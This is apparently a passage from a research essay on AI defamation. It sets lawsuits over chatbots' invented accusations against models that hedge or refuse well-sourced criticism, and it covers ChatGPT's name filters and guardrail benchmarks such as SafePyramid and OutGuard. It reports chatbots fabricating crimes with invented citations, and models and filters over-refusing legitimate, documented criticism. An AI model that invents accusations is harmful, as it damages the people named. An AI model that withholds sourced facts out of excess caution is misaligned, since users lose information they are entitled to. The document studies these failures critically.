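Starbuck sued Google over its AI's accusations of rape, a shooting and several other crimes, which he says the AI supported with invented sources. Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the accusations, according to *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025). It doesn't argue that any of them are true.

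The statement at issue in James Keene's suit against Google is closer to real events. Keene went to prison on a drug charge in the 1990s, and the FBI had him befriend a suspected serial killer there, a story dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*. AI Overviews allegedly said that Keene himself was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain that claim. The model had probably confused Keene's record with the suspected killer's.

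Keene's amended complaint, filed in October 2026, adds statements that are much closer to the truth. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists one from September, that he received a ten-year sentence in 1996 for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene denies any weapons offence. If his suit succeeds on that statement, a developer could be liable for an account of a real conviction that is mostly accurate but contains one damaging mistake.

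In Germany, the campaign group Campact won an injunction against xAI after Grok wrongly said the group received government money, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. Misinformation about the group's funding was already circulating, so Grok may have repeated a rumour rather than invented the claim.

| Dispute | Origin of the accusation | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Invented | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
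| Wolf River v. Google | Allegedly invented, with real pages cited | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Invented | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Allegedly invented, along with its sources | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Probably another man's record, plus alleged errors about his own | Amended complaint in October 2026 |
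| Campact v. xAI | False, possibly a rumour | Injunction in September 2025 |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Allegedly other companies' conduct | Injunction in May 2026, with Google planning to appeal |

None of these claimants is suing over an accurate report of a court judgment or official finding.

### Real complaints in the Munich case

The Munich case is the most worrying one for sourced criticism. A publishing house and its subsidiary brought the claim. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the company together with the German word for "scam", and the Overview for that search described subscription traps and other dishonest practices. The publishers said this information was about companies they had no connection with.

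Google replied that some of it was true of the publishers too, pointing to reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changes of name (LG München I, 2026). The court still banned eight statements about the parent company, including that it failed to unlock digital content customers had paid for, but refused to ban two others.

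So a developer can lose in court over an accusation even when real customers have complained about something similar. But a few complaints don't prove that a company generally behaves this way, and the Overview had stated that as fact. "Several reviewers say they never received their subscription" would be more defensible. A court judgment against Tarrowby is also much better evidence than an anonymous review.

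By the time of the ruling, Google's search engine was already showing new text that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Grok's answer also changed. When heise's *LG Hamburg* tested Grok after the Campact injunction, Grok correctly said that taxes don't fund the group. In both cases, the AI continued to discuss the subject and gave a better answer.

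Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects the opposite effect, with AI search tools becoming cautious and no longer naming businesses that they might confuse with others. The forecast concerns search visibility, and Manic does not measure whether models become more reluctant to criticise. Such caution would still be a rational response if correcting errors cost more than leaving names out.

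### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

In the spring of 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said that he went to prison for bribery. Hood had in fact helped expose the bribery, which involved a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. The same spring, the American law professor Jonathan Turley found that ChatGPT had accused him of sexually harassing a student and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist.

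In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It stopped partway through a reply and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response". Users and journalists soon found that the names of Hood, Turley and a few others had the same effect.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could write the name again within days. The other known blocks lasted longer. Hood's name was probably blocked because of his legal threat, and Turley's may have been blocked because of his public complaint, although he had not sued. Another blocked name belonged to a member of Italy's data protection authority, so privacy law may also have been a factor. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of blocked names or its reasons for each, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how many names were blocked or whether any still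 are.

The names caused no such problem when programmers used OpenAI's models through its developer interface. The block was therefore a filter in the ChatGPT product and isn't evidence about harmlessness training.

A filter that looks for a name blocks true and false statements about the person alike. The filter on Brian Hood's name stopped ChatGPT as soon as it reached the name. This protected Hood from the false claim that he went to prison for bribery, but it also hid the well-documented fact that he helped to expose bribery at a powerful institution, a central bank subsidiary. The filter would have stopped an answer even if it quoted a newspaper report or a court record. It also affected everyone else with the same name.

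A block of this kind fits the pattern of suppressing sourced criticism, but it suppresses unsupported opinion just as much. ChatGPT could write neither an accurate account of the bribery case nor "Hood is a fool."

### How well legal risk fits the evidence

If fear of defamation suits caused the caution, attaching a reliable source should reduce it, because the accusation is then less likely to be invented. The prompt gave GPT-5 the "Weinstein effect" page without a source, and GPT-5 refused to repeat it. This fits the explanation, but nobody has tried the same request with a court judgment attached.

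Legal risk is also a poor explanation for special caution towards powerful institutions. Henderson and colleagues explain that models are more accurate about people who appear often in their training data. ChatGPT could correctly describe the accusations against Richard Nixon, while GPT-3.5 generated a false claim that Lemley, one of the paper's authors, had misappropriated trade secrets, possibly because he writes about the subject. A developer trying to avoid invented accusations should therefore worry more about obscure people than about governments and multinationals.

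Google is the defendant in four of the seven disputes in the table, yet its Gemini 3 Flash wrote every protest flyer and limerick the Oversight Board requested. This is only weak evidence against the legal explanation, because flyers and limericks consist largely of opinion and exaggeration, which American law protects. Still, it suggests that a company can face several defamation suits without making all its models reluctant to criticise people.

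### The developer's reply

A developer could object that this argument assumes the model can distinguish true accusations from false ones. Henderson and colleagues point out that false accusations read just like true ones and can come with invented quotations from reputable newspapers. In the Wolf River and Keene cases, the AI allegedly cited real pages that didn't support its claims. So a citation doesn't show that an accusation is safe, and a developer that relaxed its rules for every reply with a citation would let some invented accusations through.

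Defending a true statement is also expensive. OpenAI needed almost two years and an expert witness to defeat Walters. Critics who rely on official documents can face lawsuits too, as did the woman described in *An Arkansas Mom Obtained Public Records About a New Data Center* (Stern, 2026). A developer gains almost nothing from any single reply, so even a small chance of a lawsuit might make refusal look sensible.

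An example with invented numbers shows how far this argument goes. Let p be the probability that an accusation is false, F the expected legal cost of a false accusation, and T the expected legal cost of a true one. The expected cost per accusation is then

E = pF + (1 − p)T

Suppose that one false accusation in 100,000 leads to a suit costing $2 million, so the expected legal cost of a false accusation (F) is $20. Suppose also that one true accusation in a million leads to a suit costing $500,000, so the expected cost of a true accusation (T) is $0.50. If the model writes from memory and 10% of its accusations are false, the expected cost per accusation (E) is $2.45. If the user supplies the court judgment and the error rate falls to 1%, E is about $0.70.

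Supplying the source cuts the expected cost by more than 70%, and most of the remaining cost comes from defending true statements. A developer who cared only about legal bills would still prefer to refuse, because a single reply earns far less than 70 cents. But that developer would have even more reason to refuse the unsourced accusation, so these numbers can't explain why a model would be stricter about (a) than about (c).

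The invented rates also greatly exaggerate the risk. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over two years, during which chatbots and search engines produced many billions of answers. Google and OpenAI can also easily pay for a legal defence that could ruin a freelance journalist.

The developer's reply is strongest when a model writes about an obscure person from memory. In that case, it is reasonable for the model to refuse or search for sources. The reply is much weaker when a user pastes in the Tarrowby judgment and asks for a summary. The developer can have the model quote the judgment, or have a second model compare the summary with it, and either check would cost far less than a lawsuit.

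## Could a model follow the rules journalists use for serious accusations?

A model could follow most of the written rules journalists have for publishing damaging claims. If a user supplies the Tarrowby judgment, the model can report the fine, name the court and include the company's defence. But it usually can't phone the company for a reply. AI assistants also often cite sources that don't support what they have written.

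A model that followed these rules would be stricter about the unsourced bribery claim (c) than about the cited fine (a), and it could still discuss the fine.

### What the codes require

The *Code of Ethics* of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association, is a voluntary guide that nobody can enforce in law. IPSO, which regulates most British newspapers, can order a paper to print a correction. The BBC and the news agency Reuters have their own rules for staff. Despite these differences, the four codes have a lot in common.

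Journalists first have to check that the claim is true. SPJ tells them to verify information before releasing it and to use original sources whenever possible. For the fine, that means reading the judgment instead of relying on a rival company's press release.

Journalists also have to tell readers where a claim comes from. SPJ says readers need to be able to judge a source's reliability and possible motives. BBC journalists should normally attribute any claim they can't corroborate. Reuters wants a source for every statement that isn't an established fact, and prefers named sources to anonymous ones.

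The accused should usually get a chance to answer. BBC's *Right of Reply* (2010), a guidance note for programme makers, treats this as a duty of fairness to anyone who faces significant criticism or an allegation of wrongdoing. The reply may also reveal a mistake before broadcast. IPSO's code is weaker. It requires a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies, but it has no general rule that newspapers must contact people before publishing.

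A story should also be proportionate to its evidence. SPJ warns against oversimplifying a story when summarising or promoting it, and IPSO's code forbids headlines that the article doesn't support. One fine for one incident wouldn't justify the headline "Serial polluter Tarrowby". If an appeal court later overturned the fine, the publisher should correct or update the story under all four codes.

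Finally, SPJ gives journalists a special obligation to act as watchdogs over government and to hold powerful people to account. A model that treated government ministries more gently than small businesses would do the opposite.

### How the codes weigh harm

"Minimize harm" is one of the four main principles in the Society of Professional Journalists' code, along with "seek truth and report it". Under the code, journalists should balance the public's need for information against potential harm or discomfort, and think carefully before naming suspects who haven't been charged. The code also gives private people a greater right than public figures to control information about themselves.

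These principles mostly affect which details a story includes. A reporter covering the Tarrowby case might leave out the name of the junior employee who opened the valve, but would still report that a court fined the company.

IPSO's code separates the two concerns more formally. The public interest can justify some harms to the people in a story. For example, a newspaper may be allowed to intrude on someone's privacy to expose a crime. The rule on accuracy has no public interest exception, so a newspaper must take care over the facts however important the story is.

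Neither code treats damage to a company's reputation as sufficient reason to withhold a true and important finding. Jin and colleagues' safety rules are stricter, since they can treat even a true report as a hazard. A developer could bring such a rule closer to the codes by applying it only to accusations that lack adequate support.

### Attribution and hedging

Here are two ways to report the fine, with invented details:

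- Attributed: "A court fined Tarrowby Chemicals £200,000 in March for dumping solvent in a river, according to the published judgment. Tarrowby denied the charge and is appealing."
- Hedged: "Some critics have raised concerns about Tarrowby's environmental record. The company says it takes its responsibilities seriously, and the full picture may be more complicated."

Both versions contain three qualifications, but a reader of the hedged version never learns that there was a court case. If we only counted qualifications, we would rate the two versions as equally cautious and miss this difference. We can tell attribution from hedging by asking what the reader learns about the evidence from each qualification.

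| Wording | What it tells the reader about the evidence |
|---|---|
| "according to the published judgment" | Where to check the claim |
| "Tarrowby denied the charge" | The court heard a denial and rejected it |
| "is appealing" | A higher court could still overturn the finding |
| "some critics have raised concerns" | Something misleading, because a court made the finding |
| "takes its responsibilities seriously" | Nothing, because any company could say this about any accusation |
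| "may be more complicated" | Nothing, because this is true of almost everything |

A quick version of the test is whether the phrase would fit equally well next to any accusation, true or false. If it would, the writer should cut it.

Whether a word passes the test depends on the story. "Alleged" is informative before a trial, because it shows that the charge is unproven, but it is misleading after a conviction. An attribution can mislead too, as in "Campaigners say a court fined Tarrowby", which makes a public record sound like one side's opinion. "Alleged" also gives the publisher little legal protection in England, because of the repetition rule.

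We can also measure how informative a caveat is. Suppose that half of the accusations a model reports are proven, and that it writes "alleged" in 90% of the unproven cases and 10% of the proven ones. A reader who sees the word can then be 90% confident that the accusation is unproven. If the model writes "alleged" in 90% of both kinds of case, the reader's confidence stays at 50%.

In a matched comparison, caveats should therefore be much rarer when the prompt includes the judgment. If the rate hardly changes, the model is adding caveats regardless of the evidence.

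### What the rules require for the insult and the bribery claim

The codes allow harsh opinions. IPSO's code lets newspapers campaign and take sides, provided they distinguish comment from fact. The insult (b) is already labelled as an opinion but gives readers no way to judge whether it is fair. A journalist would say whose opinion it is and what it is based on: "The campaigner Ana Reyes calls Tarrowby the least honest firm in its industry, pointing to the fine." (Reyes is invented too.) The BBC's rules also entitle the company to reply to significant criticism, even if the criticism is an opinion.

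A model can do the same for a user writing an opinion column. It can write the insult as the user's own view, suggest mentioning the fine, and point out that one fine doesn't show Tarrowby is worse than its competitors. Refusing would be excessive, since the codes permit the opinion.

The codes are much stricter about the bribery claim (c). A journalist who heard it would ask who was making it and how they knew, and would look for payment records or a second witness. If the evidence held up, the journalist would put the accusation to the directors. Until then, most editors wouldn't publish it, even with the word "allegedly".

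If prosecutors then charged two directors, the journalist could report the charges along with the directors' response. This would be sourced criticism of a limited kind, because the source would establish only that prosecutors had brought charges. The article shouldn't imply that the directors were guilty.

A model that follows these rules should not state the bribery as fact, but it can list the public records that might confirm the claim, draft questions for the inspectors, and write a letter asking the directors for their side. None of this requires the model to accuse anyone, and a user with a genuine story would find it far more useful than a refusal.

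### Which rules a model can apply

A model can't check a claim from memory alone. If the court judgment is in the prompt, the model can compare each sentence of its draft with the text. If it has a search tool, it can look for the judgment, though it may find the wrong case or an outdated report.

Seeking a reply is harder. A chatbot that answers within seconds can't wait for a press office to call back. An AI agent with access to email could write to the company, but someone would still have to decide how long to wait and whether the response changed the story. In the case of the fine, the model can usually take the company's position from the judgment, because the court heard the defence. It should never write that Tarrowby "did not respond to a request for comment" unless someone actually asked.

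A newspaper can also correct an article for everyone who opens it later, but a chatbot can't retract an answer that a user has already copied into a report. The developer can only improve future answers, as Google and xAI did after the German rulings.

AI assistants often get attribution wrong, even though it looks like the easiest rule to follow, since a model can add a citation to any sentence.

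### How often AI news answers get their sources wrong

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published a study of AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, then graded about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities.

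They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common cause was sourcing, with 31% of answers having serious sourcing problems, such as missing citations or citations that didn't support the claim. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst by a wide margin, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found that 13% of the quotes assistants attributed to BBC articles were either altered or missing from the article. An altered quote in an account of an accusation could change who accused whom, or of what.

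The assistants refused only about 0.5% of the questions in the October study, so in mid-2025 they were far more likely to answer a news question with a bad citation than to refuse it. But the questions covered the news in general, and few would have asked for help accusing a named company. The assistants have also changed considerably since then, so the error rates may no longer hold.

Even so, a developer shouldn't treat a citation as proof that a model has followed the rules. A second model could open each cited page and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. This check would also give the developer a reason to let the model state a well-supported accusation without hedging.

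### Giving a filter the newsroom's rules

A developer could also put a newsroom's rules into a safety classifier. Some newer classifiers take a written policy as input along with each conversation, instead of sorting text into fixed categories of harm. A news publisher could use one to permit accusations based on a court judgment and block those with no source.

*SafePyramid* tests how well models apply policies like this. It has 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model has to list every rule the chatbot broke.

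The easiest policies average 16 rules that the model can check one at a time. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, which bring the average to about 29 rules. The hardest policies express similar rules through an invented regulatory system with unfamiliar terms.

GPT-5.5, the best model overall, found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest. This scoring is strict, because a typical conversation breaks five to seven rules and a single mistake fails the whole case. Another measure counts individual mistakes. Of the rules listed by either GPT-5.5 or the answer key, the model got 10% wrong at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest.

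One common mistake, treating a view that a chatbot attributes to other people as its own, would be a serious problem for journalism. In one conversation, the policy barred the chatbot from suggesting that an AI could earn co-authorship of a paper by writing enough of it. GPT-5.5 marked a violation when the chatbot said that "some might argue" an AI deserved credit, even though the chatbot added that most academic guidelines ruled out co-authorship.

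In 54% of a sample of GPT-5.5's mistakes on ordinary rules, the model had matched words in the conversation to the rule without checking whether the rule applied. A filter that did the same could flag the sentence "Prosecutors accuse two directors of bribery, which both deny" as if the writer had made the accusation.

Models also often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, and overlooked the rest of the condition. For example, a newsroom policy might forbid accusing a company of a crime unless a court had convicted it of that crime. A model making this mistake might allow the bribery claim because the conversation mentioned that a court had fined Tarrowby for pollution.

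The weaker models did better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered. On a measure that gives some credit for near misses, the average score of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter classifier, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, rose from 23.6% to 52.4%. GPT-5.5 improved only from 54.2% to 55.5%. This method also costs more because the model has to run once for every rule.

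The benchmark has 30 scenarios about defamation, and many involve decisions an editor would recognise. One is a campus newspaper headline about a professor accused of plagiarism, written before there are any findings. Another is a press document based on the allegations in a lawsuit, written before the suit is filed. But none of the 30 starts from a published court judgment against the target, so they can't show whether a filter would let the Tarrowby fine through.

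*SafePyramid* also doesn't measure over-refusal by a chatbot using these filters. The models did decline to judge some conversations, and GPT-5.5 declined in 7.9% of cases. This suggests that a model's caution can keep it from applying the rules even when that is its only job.

### Taking the legal tests one at a time

Another approach is to have a model work through the legal definition of an offence. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tried this on German tweets. They used a scheme that breaks Germany's laws on insult and defamation into six yes-or-no questions:

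1. Does the post target a living person, or a specific group or body such as a company?
2. Is it disparaging?
3. Is it mainly an opinion rather than a factual claim?
4. Is it an abusive insult with no purpose except to defame?
5. Does it contribute to a debate of public interest?
6. Is it abusive criticism that mainly aims to offend?

The Tarrowby insult (b) reaches the fifth question. It is a disparaging opinion about a company, but it isn't purely abusive, and a company's honesty is arguably of public interest. The scheme would therefore treat it as lawful.

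The cited fine (a) and the bribery claim (c) both stop at the third question, because they are factual claims and a court would need evidence from outside the post to decide whether they were true. Gnadt and colleagues label such posts as not criminal, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. The scheme therefore gives the documented fine and the unsourced rumour the same label.

That is a large gap, because two of the three offences concern factual claims. German law punishes spreading a damaging claim about someone if it can't be proven true, and punishes knowingly spreading a false one more severely. The bribery claim could fall under either law. To handle it, the scheme would need to add a question about whether the post has a source that supports the claim.

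The scheme did help models sort criminal from lawful posts among those it covers. Gnadt and colleagues scored this sorting from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 when given only the numbers and titles of the laws, and 0.716 when it answered the six questions separately and saw labelled examples. Across four smaller models, the average rose from 0.534 with the titles to 0.592 with separate questions. Choosing a better model made more difference than any change to the prompt.

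Even the best prompted version of the smaller models flagged many lawful posts. About 13% of the 3,263 labelled tweets were criminal. The following figures apply the published error rates to 1,000 such tweets, 130 of them criminal:

| Model | Criminal posts caught | Criminal posts missed | Lawful posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B, with instructions and examples | 96 | 34 | 120 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, fine-tuned on labelled tweets | 56 | 74 | 24 |

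The fine-tuned smaller Gemma model produced far fewer false alarms than the prompted larger one, but it missed more than twice as many offences. Their overall scores were about equal, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Gnadt and colleagues would use such models to select posts for human review, and for that purpose they prefer the one that misses fewer offences. False alarms would matter more if a filter blocked posts automatically, because nobody would be there to overrule it.

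### Judging the reply instead of the request

Many guardrails check a user's request and block it before the model can answer. A request to write that Tarrowby's directors took part in bribery might look defamatory, even if the model would have replied that it had found no evidence and suggested records to check. A guardrail that checked the reply could let that answer through.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, built a guardrail of this kind called OutGuard. It uses the model's internal activity during a reply to predict whether the reply will be harmful. Several AI judges labelled the training replies, and a refusal or a warning counted as safe even if the request was harmful. Li and Zhan tested OutGuard on LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5, which accept both images and text.

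The table compares OutGuard with LoD, an existing guardrail that judges requests, and with a version of LoD that Li and Zhan retrained to judge replies. "Blocked" is the share of safe replies that the guardrail stopped, and "missed" is the share of harmful replies that it let through.

| Guardrail | LLaVA: blocked | LLaVA: missed | Qwen: blocked | Qwen: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoD | 62.5% | 0.3% | 63.9% | 0.0% |
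| LoD, retrained on replies | 11.2% | 9.5% | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| OutGuard | 7.5% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 1.2% |

Over-refusal fell sharply, but the share of harmful replies that got through was higher than with the original LoD, by about 5 percentage points for LLaVA and 1 for Qwen. Most of the drop in over-refusal came from switching to judging replies, since retraining LoD to do this cut over-refusal by about 50 points.

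The results were much worse for harmless requests that look harmful, which could easily include requests about documented bribery or pollution. With OutGuard, LLaVA still refused 58% of these requests and Qwen refused 63%. The other guardrails led to refusal rates between 71% and 100%, but even OutGuard's rates would be too high for a journalist.

Nobody appears to have tested OutGuard on defamation. Because the guardrail judges replies, it could learn to recognise whether a reply attributes an accusation or states it as fact. But like other classifiers, it couldn't distinguish a true report of a fine from an invented one, so replies would also need to be checked against the source.

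### Cite a source or decline

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much simpler rule for news. A model would refuse to write a news article unless it had verified the information in reliable sources, which it would have to cite. Verified journalists could use a version without this restriction.

The proposal followed an experiment in which Khan and colleagues collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found to be false and turned them into 440 requests for articles in eight languages. Llama 3.3 70B often complied. In English, it wrote 68% of the requested articles about the United States and nearly all of those about several other regions.

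The researchers then added a search step. The model turned each request into a search query, collected five documents, and wrote the article only if it judged that they supported the claim. This reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%.

Khan and colleagues also tried 400 requests based on true claims. The model wrote nearly all of these articles without the search step, but significantly fewer with it. They call this "over-skepticism" and suggest that the model treated ambiguous or incomplete evidence as a reason to reject the claim. The search step therefore reduced harmful output but increased refusals of acceptable requests, which is the opposite of OutGuard's trade-off.

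The quality of the check depended on what the search could find. It was usually most accurate for claims about the United States, and it did poorly in Igbo, a Nigerian language with relatively little text online. A small Nigerian newspaper's well-documented report about an oil company could fail the check because the search found too little other coverage.

The rule would give sensible results for two of the Tarrowby statements. The model could report the fine if it found the judgment, and it would decline to report the bribery claim. But the rule would prevent most people from using a model to write the first report of any wrongdoing, because there would be no earlier report to cite. The exemption for journalists only partly solves this, because whistleblowers and campaigners often have no press credentials, and in some countries the government decides who gets them.

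Developers could keep the benefits of the rule and avoid some of these drawbacks. A document the user supplies should count as a source, so that someone who has the Tarrowby judgment doesn't need a search engine to find it. If the model can't confirm that the document is genuine, it should say that it is relying on the user's copy. It could also leave out an unsupported sentence and write the rest of the article, as long as it told the user what it had left out.

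The wording of a refusal matters as well. Silva, Franz and Kroehler (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming a Newsbot*, describe testing an election chatbot for Spotlight PA, a Pennsylvania news organisation. Its developers had built it around prepared questions and answers. Silva and colleagues analysed more than 3,000 queries and responses and concluded that tighter restrictions made wrong answers less likely but left more questions unanswered. They warn that users may see a vague refusal as evasive, or even as a sign of editorial bias.

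They recommend that the chatbot explain why it can't answer. For the bribery claim, it could write, "I found no court record or published report that Tarrowby's directors bribed inspectors, so I can't state it as fact. If you have documents, I can help you check them." The user then knows what evidence is missing and what would change the answer, which they wouldn't learn from "I can't help write accusations against a company."

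## What is lost when models withhold criticism, and what when they accuse falsely?

If a model leaves out Tarrowby's fine (a), the public misses a true and useful fact. Inventing the bribery (c) harms directors who may have done nothing wrong. Silence usually does more harm when the accusation is well documented and the target is powerful, while a false statement is usually worse when the accusation has no source and the target is a private person or a small firm.

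Nobody appears to have measured how much harm chatbots do by withholding criticism or by making false accusations. The best evidence on the value of criticism comes from research on newspapers and corporate fraud. This research can show what kind of damage follows when scrutiny disappears, but not how much of that damage a hedging model would cause.

### How many people an omission could reach

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of people use one for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, but only 1% call it their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. The figures come from the institute's annual survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026).

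The latest American figures are similar. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% never did. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that a smaller share, 8%, asked chatbots about that year's elections, and most of them wanted to know about candidates or issues.

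These surveys miss people who look up an organisation without thinking of it as news, such as a customer asking whether Tarrowby is a reliable supplier. No survey appears to count such questions. The nearest figure is from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which found that 24% of people in six countries used AI weekly to look for information of any kind.

Models reach many more people through search engines. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Most Americans therefore see text that a model has selected and condensed, even if they never open a chatbot.

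Surveys of the public also don't show what happens when reporters and campaigners use models to search long documents or draft articles. Suppose a reporter gives a model a 90-page judgment against Tarrowby and asks for the main findings. If the summary leaves out the fine and the reporter doesn't notice, the article's readers won't learn about it, even those who don't use AI.

### What happened when newspapers closed

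In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) studied 33 closures of American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015. They compared factories, shops and other workplaces in counties that lost a paper with workplaces elsewhere, from three years before each closure to three years after. All the workplaces belonged to publicly traded companies, and federal agencies had penalised each workplace at least once.

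After a closure, penalties rose 15.2% compared with workplaces elsewhere, while the number of violations rose only 1.1%. So offences seem to have become more serious, but not much more common. Toxic releases rose about 18.3% in a smaller sample that had data on them.

Heese and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the increase was caused by a struggling local economy, which could both close a newspaper and tempt companies to cut corners. The increase was concentrated at larger firms and those with the most local press coverage, whereas a weak economy should have affected less visible firms in the same county too. The statistical evidence for that difference is fairly weak. The increase was also concentrated in counties with few newspapers. The researchers found the same effect when they looked only at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising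 away from local papers.

The study could count only the violations that agencies detected. If newspaper stories had been alerting the agencies, some violations would have gone undetected after a newspaper closed, and the true increase would be larger than the measured one.

Newspaper closures also cost taxpayers money. In *Financing dies in darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) examined 204 closures in counties with no more than three daily papers, counting a paper as closed if it cut back to fewer than four days a week. Starting three years after a closure, local governments paid about 0.055 percentage points more interest on new bonds. The increase was about twice as large for bonds repaid from a particular project's income, where officials can more easily misuse the money.

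Gao and colleagues put the cost at $650,000 for an average bond issue, assuming that interest rates rise by 0.1 percentage points. If rates rose by 0.055 points, the cost would be about $360,000. Gao and colleagues also compared each county that lost a newspaper with a neighbour of similar population that still had one, and found that the gap in interest rates widened by 0.073 points.

The study found signs that local government became less efficient after a closure. For example, government employees' share of all wages in the county rose by 1.3 percentage points.

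Gao and colleagues also describe Bell, a California city of about 37,000 people whose local paper shut down in the late 1990s. The city manager's salary rose from $72,000 in 1993 to $787,637 in 2010. Residents had tried for years to interest the media before the Los Angeles Times investigated in 2010. Two months later, prosecutors charged eight officials, alleging that they had stolen $5.5 million in public funds.

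### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find who had started the chain of events that exposed the alleged fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually described as the whistleblower.

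Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the media 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, 7%. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. Journalists therefore seem to matter most in the biggest cases, though some may have had secret tips from employees.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and exposed frauds that had already begun.

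The first study also shows why a model shouldn't simply turn away people with unsourced allegations. An employee who has seen fraud may have no published source to cite, and speaking up is risky. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

### Why a hedging chatbot does less damage than a closure

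When a local newspaper closes, there may be nobody to attend the council meeting or read the court file, so some facts never become public. A chatbot that hedges about Tarrowby's fine normally causes a much smaller loss, because it only makes a known fact harder to find. The judgment is still in the court's records and in any articles about it online.

The evidence is mixed on whether companies respond when the press publicises facts that are already known. Heese and colleagues cite research finding that Russian companies improved their governance after critical coverage in the British and American press, apparently because the problems reached a wider audience. But they also cite a study of executive pay in which companies didn't respond to press coverage.

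The 15.2% rise in corporate penalties after newspaper closures is therefore not a sound estimate of the effect of hedging by chatbots. The closures had their effect mainly where few other papers remained, whereas most people who get news from chatbots also get it elsewhere. Chatbots might contribute to closures by drawing readers away from news sites, but they could do that even if they reported every fine accurately.

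Research suggests that companies and local governments behave better when someone is likely to expose them, and that large firms respond the most. If models made exposure less likely, we should expect their behavior to worsen somewhat.

### Who pays for a false accusation

The target of a false accusation can lose a job, friends or a large contract. Wolf River, a solar company, says it lost such a contract. False accusations also hurt readers who avoid an honest firm because of them, and they may make it harder for people with real evidence of wrongdoing to be heard.

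Some readers will doubt what they read. Haner found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes. But readers spot mistakes most easily in subjects they already know, and few people know much about a small company or a private individual.

A model's false accusations can spread because they look like true ones. A user may copy one into a report or a social media post, perhaps with a citation that doesn't support it. That post can then become a source for other AI search tools. The model may also repeat the accusation to other people who ask about the target.

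The target of a chatbot's false accusation may not find out for a long time. When a newspaper publishes an accusation, the target can read it and respond. But chatbot conversations are private, so the directors of Tarrowby might learn about the invented bribery only after a customer mentioned it.

Large institutions can protect themselves from false accusations better than private people and small firms can. Their press offices can publish a denial, and their lawyers know how to reach the model's developer. A reader who looks up a multinational will find plenty of other information, while a false accusation against a private person may be the only thing a prospective employer finds. Losing a $150,000 contract would hardly affect a multinational, but it could bankrupt a firm with five employees.

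But an institution's size sometimes makes a false accusation more dangerous, because more people rely on the institution. A false report that a bank is about to fail could lead customers to withdraw their money, and a false accusation against a health ministry could persuade people to refuse a safe vaccine.

### Weighing the two mistakes

A simple rule compares the expected benefit of a true statement with the expected harm of a false one. Let p be the probability that an accusation is false, B the benefit to the public if it is true, and H the harm if it is false. If silence counts as zero, stating the accusation is worthwhile when

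(1 − p)B > pH, or equivalently p < B / (B + H)

The rule doesn't apply to the insult to Tarrowby (b), because nobody can say whether it is true.

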